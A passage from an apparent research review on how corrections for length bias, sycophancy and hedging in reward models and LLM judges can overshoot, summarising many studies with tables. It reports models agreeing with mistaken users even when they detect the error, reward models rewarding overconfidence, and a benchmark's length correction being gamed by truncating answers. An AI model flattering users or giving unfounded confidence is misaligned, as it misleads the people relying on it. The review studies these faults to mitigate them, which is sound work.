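### How far the comparison between people and models goes

People and model judges who are warned about a bias correct for it without measuring how large it is. The students in the second persuasion experiment could not have known that reading carefully had already removed the bias.

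The evidence for people goes further, because Petty and colleagues warned readers who had almost no bias and saw the effect reverse. Neither Yin and colleagues nor De Baer and colleagues ran the equivalent test on an LLM judge. Claude Sonnet 4 would be a good candidate, because Soumik found that without any warning it leaned slightly towards shorter answers but still chose a complete answer over a truncated one 96% of the time. If a warning about padding led it to start choosing truncated answers, that would be overcorrection. Training can push an evaluator that far, since Fein and colleagues found reward models that penalised length, but we don't yet know whether a sentence in a prompt can.

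It is also unclear whether an LLM judge has anything like a theory of how large its bias is. People seem to have one, and they apply it as a separate step. Petty and colleagues could observe this because they gave their instruction after the speech. An LLM judge usually gets its warning together with the answers, so the warning may change both how it reads them and how it scores them. Human raters normally study their guidelines before they start, so the guidelines may affect them in the same way.

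The effect of a warning is easier to measure on a model judge than on a person. A developer can run the same judge on the same answers with and without the warning and see how much its verdicts change. A person can't unread a warning, so measuring its effect on people takes two groups.

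## Length: from rewarding long answers to penalising them

Early reward models favoured long answers largely because the raters did. In the human ratings described in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the AlpacaEval benchmark's documentation, people chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. A rule that always picked the longer answer matched the majority of raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single rater matched against the majority of the others. A reward model trained on choices like these can predict them fairly well from length alone.

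The designers of AlpacaEval did not adjust for length at first, because people and the automated judge had similar preferences about it. That became a problem once developers competed on the benchmark's leaderboard. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

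### Set penalties and fitted penalties

The simplest remedy subtracts a constant times the length of the answer, for example:

corrected reward = reward − 0.001 × length

This fixed correction takes 0.3 points more from an answer that is 300 words longer than its rival, whether or not the reward model already favoured length. A second team that applies the same penalty takes off another 0.3 points.

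Even the effect of a single penalty is hard to predict, because reward models use very different scales. Fein and colleagues used several reward models to score good and bad answers from the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The average gap between good and bad answers was 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, a recent model, and 0.005 for an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. A difference of 0.3 points would be small compared with the first gap but 60 times the second.

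Other methods estimate how strongly the reward depends on length and remove that. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, begin with an ordinary reward model and train a small second network to predict its rewards from length alone. They then train the two in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model's loss during this stage is

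loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where r is the reward, r̂ is the reward predicted from length, and ρ is the correlation between them. The preference loss keeps the model close to the raters' choices. Because the second network keeps re-fitting its curve to the changing rewards, this is a residual correction. Once the correlation reaches zero, the extra term is zero too, and a second team using the same method would have nothing to remove. An earlier method called ODIN also separates length from quality, but assumes that reward rises with length in a straight line.

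The fitted curves levelled off among longer answers and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. A constant penalty per word can therefore overcorrect among longer answers.

Residual corrections can also overshoot if their target is wrong. Part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality, and training the correlation to zero removes that part too. A padded answer would then lose to an equally good answer without the padding. The preference loss counteracts this, so the actual effect should be smaller.

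### What Bu and colleagues meant by overcorrection

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reported that existing methods for removing length bias tend to overcorrect. Their main experiment compared an uncorrected reward model with two corrected ones, one using ODIN and the other using a method that adjusts the training data. They split the test pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The "length-sensitive" pairs are apparently those in which the rater chose the longer answer, and the "length-neutral" pairs are the rest.

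The uncorrected model disagreed with the raters on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones. These rates were 45% and 39% with ODIN, and 44% and 37% with the data adjustment. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 58% with ODIN and 59% with the data adjustment. The correlation between reward and length, originally 0.51, became slightly negative with both methods, at −0.07 with ODIN and −0.11 with the data adjustment.

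Most of what Bu and colleagues call overcorrection is therefore lost agreement with raters who preferred the longer answer. Some of those raters may have been right, and others may have been swayed by length, the bias the methods were meant to remove. Bu and colleagues' own method, which estimates from each question how much length should count, had the highest accuracy (63%), but it still erred more often on the length-neutral pairs (47%) than on the length-sensitive ones (30%). This test can't show whether a method makes a sensible allowance for length or copies the raters' bias.

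The effects on generators are better evidence. Training with the uncorrected reward model made answers about a third longer than before RLHF, while training with the data-adjusted one made them more than a third shorter. When GPT-4o compared the two generators' answers, the data-adjusted generator lost 45% of the comparisons and won 25%. It did worst on length-sensitive questions, but even on length-neutral ones it lost slightly more often than it won. ODIN changed the average length very little, and its generator came out nearly even with the uncorrected one, with 28% wins and 31% losses. The data adjustment therefore probably overcorrected, unless GPT-4o's own bias toward longer answers decided the result, while the evidence that ODIN overcorrected is weaker.

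### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues corrected the published score and left the judge alone. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a generator's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The analyst fits a regression to the verdicts:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ tanh(d/s) + instruction term

Here d is the difference in length between the generator's answer and the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. To get the length-controlled win rate, the analyst sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted chance of winning over all instructions.

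This is a residual correction, because φ comes from the verdicts. If φ is 0.6 and one of two equally good answers is one standard deviation longer, length adds 0.46 to the longer answer's log-odds of winning. It then wins 61% of the time, and the adjustment brings this back to 50%. If the judge is neutral about length, φ is about zero and the adjustment changes almost nothing. If the judge penalises length just as strongly, φ is −0.6 and the adjustment raises the longer answer from 39% to 50%. A fixed deduction of 0.46 would instead put the longer answer at 39% with the neutral judge and 29% with the penalising one.

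The analyst fits φ separately for each generator, using one judge's verdicts. Anyone who changes the judge has to fit φ again, because the old φ would act as a fixed correction. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the generators together, and reused those estimates so that old scores wouldn't change whenever a new model joined the leaderboard. With a new judge, those estimates would also be out of date unless the analyst redid them.

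A regression fitted to a judge's verdicts also accounts for corrections already made in the judge's prompt, because it would remove only the preference left after them. According to Ecosyste.ms, the designers of AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge had changed a borrowed prompt to reduce the judge's preference for long answers. The judge still chose the longer answer 68% of the time.

The adjustment made the benchmark harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, depending on how much detail it was told to give. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%.

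But φ combines a judge's preference for length with any real link between length and quality. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping only some strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The ordinary win rate was an appropriately low 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. A generator whose answers are longer when they contain more useful information could lose credit for the same reason.

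Length-controlled win rates also remain somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as researchers changed the length they asked for. Part of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since too tight a limit forces a model to leave things out.

### Reward models that penalise padding

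Fein and colleagues tested length bias while holding correctness fixed. They had a small Llama model attempt each grade-school maths problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The same model rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the lengthened ones 477.

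Five reward models scored the solutions. One was the older DeBERTa model, and the other four were recent and mostly near the top of the reward model leaderboard at the time. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after Fein and colleagues applied their own correction. If length had no effect, the concise and verbose columns would match.

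| Reward model | Concise correct: before / after (%) | Verbose correct: before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance unless the correct solution was much longer than the wrong one, so its 83.7% reflects length rather than skill at maths. The four newer models scored 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was verbose. Even if padding deserves a penalty, preferring a wrong solution to a right one is a mistake. The small Llama model may have caused some of the drop by introducing faulty steps while rewriting, but a drop of 25 points is hard to explain that way.

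Fein and colleagues blame this reversal on how the developers curated the training data. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the same reward model with and without the curation. A scorer can also prefer short text without any correction. BLEU, a score for machine translation, is based on the share of a translation's words and short phrases that also occur in a human translation. On that measure alone, a translation that stopped after a few safe words could get a perfect score, so BLEU's designers added a penalty for brevity. Showing that a scorer has overcorrected therefore requires knowing how it behaved before the correction.

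### How the correction by Fein and colleagues works

The correction removes the direction p that stands for wordiness from a reward model's internal activations h. In most reward models, the last step is a weighted sum of those activations, r = w·h. Removing p completely then gives

r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p)

The factor w·p is the amount by which wordiness raises the reward. It is positive in the DeBERTa model, so the formula lowers the rewards of wordy answers, but it would raise them in a model that penalises wordiness, where w·p is negative. If w·p is zero, nothing changes. Applying the correction twice has the same effect as applying it once, because no activation along p remains after the first. This makes it a residual correction, so two teams that both removed the same direction could not overcorrect by combining their corrections.

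The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions in all five models, and it brought the DeBERTa model back to about chance on both. On the wider range of answers in RewardBench 2, the five models' average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

### Why reward can still rise with length

On RewardBench 2, all four newer models tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is consistent with the maths results, because the maths test compared solutions that differed in length but had the same answer, whereas the benchmark mixes good and bad answers to many kinds of question. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) divides what makes an answer preferable into qualities that don't depend on length, including correctness, and the amount of information, which does. If each extra word in a mixed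 set brings 0.010 points of quality on average and the reward model subtracts 0.004 for length, reward still rises by 0.006 per word, but the longer of two equally good answers gets a lower reward.

Pooling answers to different prompts also inflates the correlation between length and reward, because some prompts get both longer answers and higher rewards. Fein and colleagues measured this on AlpacaEval prompts, with 64 answers to each. The absolute value of the correlation averaged 0.32 across the five models with all the answers pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt.

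An engineer who looks only at the pooled correlation could easily make things worse. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbose solutions more than any other model did, yet its correlation of 0.37 on RewardBench 2 would seem to justify a length penalty. Fein and colleagues' correction raised that correlation to 0.44 and greatly improved the model's scores on verbose solutions. For the DeBERTa model, which did reward padding, the correction cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

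### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many answers to one prompt, so the relevant correlation between length and reward is the one among those answers. Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that fits the relation between length and reward over a whole pool of answers and then subtracts it. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval.

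| Reward model | No correction | Direction removed | Fit to pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 |

The pooled fit worked as intended, cutting the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, it turned a positive correlation negative in three models and made AllenAI-Llama-8B's already negative correlation more negative. The method is a residual correction because it measures the remaining bias before subtracting it, but it measures that bias across pooled prompts when it should measure it within each prompt. On maths questions it corrected too little, leaving all four newer models favouring longer solutions.

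Removing the wordiness direction brought the correlations closer to zero but did not always improve the choice of answer. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it 51 to 54% of the time for four models, but only 46% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. On maths, the average share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models hardly changed, perhaps because their rewards had almost no correlation with length among ordinary solutions to the same problem. Their penalty for padding was clear only when Fein and colleagues deliberately added heavy padding to solutions.

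### Length preferences of LLM judges

Soumik's signed length scores for five LLM judges come from 50 pairs of answers. Each pair has a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words), which a model wrote to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge's score is the share of its choices that went to the longer answer minus the share that went to the shorter one.

| Judge | Length preference |
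|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude's score of −0.12 is a difference of six verdicts, which could easily be chance unless Claude called most of the other pairs ties. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be easily explained by chance.

Soumik treats a tie as the unbiased verdict on these pairs. But if the extra text is filler, the shorter answer is arguably better and a good judge should choose it. The ideal score would then be below zero, and Claude may be closer to it than GPT-4o. Soumik partly accepts this and describes Claude and GPT-4o as more sensitive to quality than the other judges.

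To check that the judges weren't simply choosing short answers, Soumik gave them 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This rules out a strong preference for brevity, but the judges could still have a milder one, because an answer missing more than half its content is easy to reject. A harder test would remove only one useful sentence, such as the warning about cooling the rice.

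The preferences also changed with the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, Claude's score moved from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. Adding a scoring rubric and a second run with the answers in the opposite order brought the scores to +0.14 for Claude and +0.28 for GPT-4o. None of these changes targeted length specifically. A developer who measured GPT-4o's preference with a plain prompt would find almost nothing to correct, and could then introduce a clear preference for padding by asking the judge to reason step by step.

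## Sycophancy: from agreeing too readily to rejecting valid corrections

Sycophancy is harder to correct than padding. Padding adds nothing to an answer, so a correction for length can treat all of it alike, but users are often right. If the person asking about frozen rice replies, "Shouldn't I cool it first?", the best answer is yes. A correction for sycophancy has to reduce agreement with users who are mistaken without reducing agreement with users who are right.

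*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) defines a response as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, such as stating a belief, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response less truthful, less critical or less complete. A model that changes its answer because the user has supplied good evidence meets the first two conditions but not the third. A rater who checks only the first two will mark that model down.

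A correction that makes a model less likely to accept any claim, right or wrong, can easily do more harm than good. In an invented example, users are right 80% of the time, and a model accepts 95% of their correct claims and 60% of their incorrect ones, so it makes the wrong choice in 16% of cases. Lowering both acceptance rates by 30 points halves its sycophancy, measured as how often it accepts incorrect claims, but raises its errors to 34%. Lowering both rates by the same amount reduces errors only if users are wrong more than half the time.

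### Yielding and updating

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two kinds of agreement separately with a two-turn test. The model first answers a question by itself. A simulated user then either names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or supplies a reference note supporting the right answer. *Unsupported yielding* is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons after the user names a wrong one. *Rational updating* is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after receiving the note.

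They tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and algebra problems (AQuA). Before any intervention, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, and average updating ranged from 54% to 64%. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered average updating by 7 to 15 points. The models may already have been discounting what users told them, although the words "I think" also make a claim sound less certain.

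Ma and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The "anti-pressure" pairs trained the models to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back, but included no cases in which they should change their answer. "Joint" training added pairs that trained them to revise their answers in response to evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

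| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-FEVER | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
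| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

The trade-off is clearest on EX-FEVER, where anti-pressure training reduced the model's acceptance of reference notes more than it reduced its yielding to unsupported challenges. On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained model had yielded to 91% of unsupported challenges and accepted 80% of reference notes. If those rates also held for the test questions, the trained model still yielded to more than half of the challenges but accepted only about a quarter of the notes.

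On PopQA, the same training improved both behaviours. This may be because a PopQA note usually states the answer outright, while on a true-or-false question the model can only keep or reverse its answer.

Anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases across the four models and four datasets. Updating got worse in nine of those 12, but this count includes any drop in either measure of updating, however small. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the drop of 3.0 points amounts to about two questions. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which had rarely yielded before the training and yielded more after it.

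Joint training improved yielding and both measures of updating in nine of the 16 cases, compared with three for anti-pressure training alone. In the other seven cases, joint training improved at least one measure but made another worse.

### Whether the two behaviours can be separated

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that respond most to each kind of message. Depending on the model and dataset, 38% to 90% of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the top 50 for updating. By chance, the overlap would be below 0.03%. The two kinds of message also shifted the models' internal activations in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). But each kind was compared with no message at all, so some of the overlap may come from components that respond to any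 follow-up.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* because they changed the models and observed the effect. In each of two open-weight models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported deference to mistaken users. The altered models deferred less, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts, reference works and software tools. Their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights they selected were the same.

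Larger models show a similar pattern in their behaviour. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones from trustworthy sources. A system prompt against sycophancy also made models less responsive to these sources, even though it mentioned only users.

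Other work suggests that a correction could reduce agreement with false claims only, at least when the model can judge the claim correctly. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. In 12 open-weight models, many of the same heads responded to false statements whether the model was assessing a claim on its own or answering a user who believed it. Disabling these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. The model therefore seems to detect that the user is wrong and sometimes agree anyway. A correction could in principle use that signal, but the signal depends on the model's own judgment, so it would mark a correct claim as false when the model is mistaken and the user is right.

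### How often trained models accept a valid correction

In the updating test, the user supplies evidence. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when the user is right but gives no evidence. They took 1,000 cases where a model had answered incorrectly, added a message in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer, and counted how often the model accepted the suggestion.

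Their method, SMART, explores many chains of reasoning, rewards each step for reducing the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and then trains the model on those chains. They compared SMART with fine-tuning on examples of disagreeing with false claims, the reinforcement learning method GRPO, and prompting the model to think step by step. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of correct answers when the question contained a user's false belief, and the second is the percentage of valid corrections accepted.

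| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 4.2 / 75.2 | 9.3 / 60.9 | 7.5 / 73.3 |
| Anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | 20.1 / 35.2 | 23.8 / 27.4 | 21.6 / 46.7 |
| GRPO | 28.0 / 47.8 | 31.4 / 35.9 | 37.0 / 50.2 |
| SMART | 48.4 / 72.1 | 42.6 / 64.8 | 50.3 / 79.6 |

The fine-tuned models rejected more than half of the valid corrections, yet they still gave wrong answers to most of the misleading questions. Because the first error is too much resistance to users and the second is too little, a single figure for net bias would average them and could come out near zero. SMART did much better than fine-tuning on both measures. Two of the three models also accepted more corrections with SMART than with the step-by-step prompt.

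The comparison omits the untreated models' acceptance rates, so it doesn't show how far fine-tuning lowered them. The right acceptance rate is also unclear. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a model should change its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model could reasonably reject some of these suggestions, since the users gave no reasons and said they weren't sure. But SMART's results show that a model can accept most such suggestions without becoming easy to mislead.

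Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish a model that corrects its mistakes from one that gives in to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave several frontier models arithmetic problems and then challenged their answers. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. It often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% without a challenge to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies ended up correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no working. A developer who penalised every change of answer would discourage Sonnet from correcting its mistakes as well as Haiku from giving in.

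### Reward models and users' opinions

Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on the five reward models they had tested for length. They used only questions on which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest reward when the user hadn't suggested anything. They added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message. An ideal reward model would favor wrong suggestions 0% of the time and right ones 100% of the time.

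| Reward model | Sides with wrong users (%) | Sides with right users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

None of the five reward models shows clear overcorrection. Even the most resistant, Skywork-Qwen-8B, chose the answer that agreed with a mistaken user in almost a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise have chosen the right one. The four newer models also penalised padded maths solutions, so a reward model can be overcorrected for length yet undercorrected for sycophancy.

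Some of the figures for users who were right are lower than expected. Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked the correct answer first on all of these questions, but it stopped doing so in 11% of cases after the user suggested that answer. This could be a mild penalty for agreement, or the rewards may just vary when the prompt changes.

The method Fein and colleagues used to correct for length didn't work for sycophancy. It removes the direction that represents agreement, which takes away any reward for agreeing, whether or not the user is right. They found that it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other trade-offs.

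### Balancing the preference data

Another option is to make sure that agreeing is the better answer as often as it is the worse one in the training data. Suppose a reward model can't tell whether the user is right, and can only learn a bonus δ for agreeing. In a share q of the training pairs the user is right and the rater chooses the answer that agrees. In the remaining pairs the user is wrong and the rater chooses the answer that disagrees. The usual loss for a reward model then becomes

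loss = −q log σ(δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−δ)

which is smallest when

δ = log( q / (1 − q) )

δ is zero when the data contain equal numbers of right and wrong users. If only 20% of the users are right, δ is −1.4, a penalty on agreement large enough that the agreeing answer loses 80% of the time regardless of the facts. If every user is wrong, the loss has no minimum, and the penalty keeps growing as long as training continues. A reward model that can partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will depend less on agreement, but unbalanced data will still bias it in the same direction.

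A developer can build balanced pairs by writing each question twice, once with a user who believes the right answer and once with a user who believes a wrong one, and preferring the correct response both times. The joint training by Ma and colleagues comes close to this, but their data were uneven, with 336 pairs about resisting pressure and 875 about updating for Llama-3.1-8B. In their test, every helpful message contained evidence and no wrong one did, so a model could do well by trusting anything that looked like a reference note. A more complete dataset would also include users who are right but give no evidence, and users who support a false claim with a misleading source.

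Balancing the data also means choosing how much a user's opinion should count as evidence. If 80% of real users are right, a scorer with no other information should give agreement a bonus of log 4, or about 1.4. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong users removes that bonus, much as correcting for length can remove the part of the length correlation that reflects real quality.

### How common overcorrection is

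Most of the overcorrection described so far comes from small models that researchers trained for an experiment. For models already on the market, the broadest evidence suggests that they agree too readily. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with another person. For each decision, they sent two messages, from users leaning opposite ways. They had a Claude model count the reasons for and against the user's leaning in each reply. An even-handed adviser would give both users the same reasons, so on average half of them would support the user's leaning.

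All 102 models gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024. If developers had generally overcorrected, at least some of these models should have given more reasons against the user's leaning. For this kind of advice, the corrections seem to have been too weak, or commercial pressure may have offset them.

The survey didn't test whether the models would accept a valid correction, and a model can give slanted advice while resisting factual corrections. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or with uncritical support for a user's judgments. Results can also vary with the form of pushback. In Huang and Zhang's test on moral questions, the models that changed their verdicts most when a user stated the opposite opinion were not generally the ones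 that changed most when a user merely challenged the answer. Net overcorrection therefore appears uncommon in advice, but it could be common in factual disputes, where the evidence covers far fewer models.

Users may be correcting for sycophancy too. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. They suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it while still learning from what the chatbot says. A chatbot prompted to be even more sycophantic did not bring decisions significantly closer together than having no chat.

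### How three corrections could punish correct agreement

In the earlier example, a user asks whether the rice should be cooled first. The developer has trained the generator to keep its answers when users object, using only examples in which the user was wrong, so it is less likely to agree. When it does agree, a rater who has heard that chatbots give in under pressure is suspicious of an answer that begins "You're right". The rater doesn't know about the toxin and chooses an answer that defends the original advice. An LLM judge whose prompt contains a warning about flattery makes the same choice.

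The standard result for RLHF, used earlier to calculate the average length of answers after training, also shows how these corrections could add up. If the training strength β is 1 and the rater's and judge's preferences both feed into the reward r, corrections to the generator and to the reward add in log-odds. Assume also that a correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 over an incorrect one, that the raw bias adds 1 to any answer that agrees with the user, and that the developer, rater and judge each subtract 1 from such answers. The table shows how often the trained generator would give the correct answer.

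| Corrections | User is right (%) | User is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 62 |
| 1 | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | 62 | 92 |
| 3 | 38 | 97 |

With all three corrections, the generator would usually give the wrong answer when the user is right. A team that tested it only on cases where the user is wrong would see a steady improvement from 62% to 97%.

This prediction is based on invented numbers. The first step has the strongest evidence, since Ma and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues both found that training against sycophancy can leave a model too resistant. The evidence for the other two steps is weaker. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still favoured wrong users too often, which suggests that the raters or automated judges behind them had not overcorrected. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the evaluator can check the claim. A rater who knows that reheating may not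 destroy the toxin in rice has a good reason to choose the answer that agrees with the user, even if "You're right" sounds suspicious.

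## Hedging and stated confidence

A model that states a guess as fact should express more doubt, and one that adds caveats that tell the reader nothing should drop them. The same answer can have both faults. For example, a model might promise that frozen rice will be perfectly safe to eat, then add that it is only an AI and that freezers vary. A rater who marks down all hedging discourages the empty caveats but makes the unfounded promise look better, and a rater who rewards all hedging does the reverse.

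A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If its stated confidence is 90% on every answer, it is overconfident by 30 points. It would be calibrated at 60% on every answer, but the user still couldn't tell which answers to check. A more useful model might give 90% confidence on 50 questions and get 45 right, then give 30% on the other 50 and get 15 right. It is also calibrated, and its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Lowering the confidence of every answer by the same amount can't produce that separation.

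General expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. The hedges carried a little information, so a developer would lose it by removing them all or adding one to every answer. Models rarely gave the most useful kind of caveat. When a question left out necessary information, only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first.

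Two messages can also sound equally unsure but differ in how well they help people tell right from wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read conversations about placing puzzle pieces and rated whether the latest placement was correct. Two styles of hedged message scored 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100 for apparent confidence. People rated correct placements 27.7 points above wrong ones with the first style, but only 8.8 points above with the second.

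### Reward models and hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models rank answers in the ideal order described earlier, from best to worst: plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong. They hedged an answer by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before it.

All five reward models preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. Adding the hedge to only the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models therefore still rewarded overconfidence, even though they penalised padding.

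Fein and colleagues then removed the direction that represents hedging from the models' activations, as they had for wordiness. The table shows results before and after this correction. The first two columns of figures are simple averages over four sets of questions. The second column covers only questions the reward model got right without hedging.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer (%) | Prefers plain correct answer (%) | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) |
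|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34 / 46 | 70 / 59 | 9.4 / −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 / 60 | 99 / 63 | 30.6 / −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 / 64 | 97 / 68 | 23.1 / 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 / 70 | 95 / 72 | 22.6 / 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 / 60 | 98 / 65 | 27.1 / 0.8 |

The correction worked almost perfectly by the measure in the last column, with a very slight overcorrection in two models. But the second column shows that on 28 to 41% of the questions they had got right, the corrected models gave a correct answer a higher reward when it added needless doubt. A model that followed the ideal ranking would never do this.

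The correction made the preference for hedging depend more on whether the reward model got the question right. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged correct answer on 98% of the questions it got right and 94% of those it got wrong. After it, the figures fell to 65% and 39%.

### One correction at different strengths

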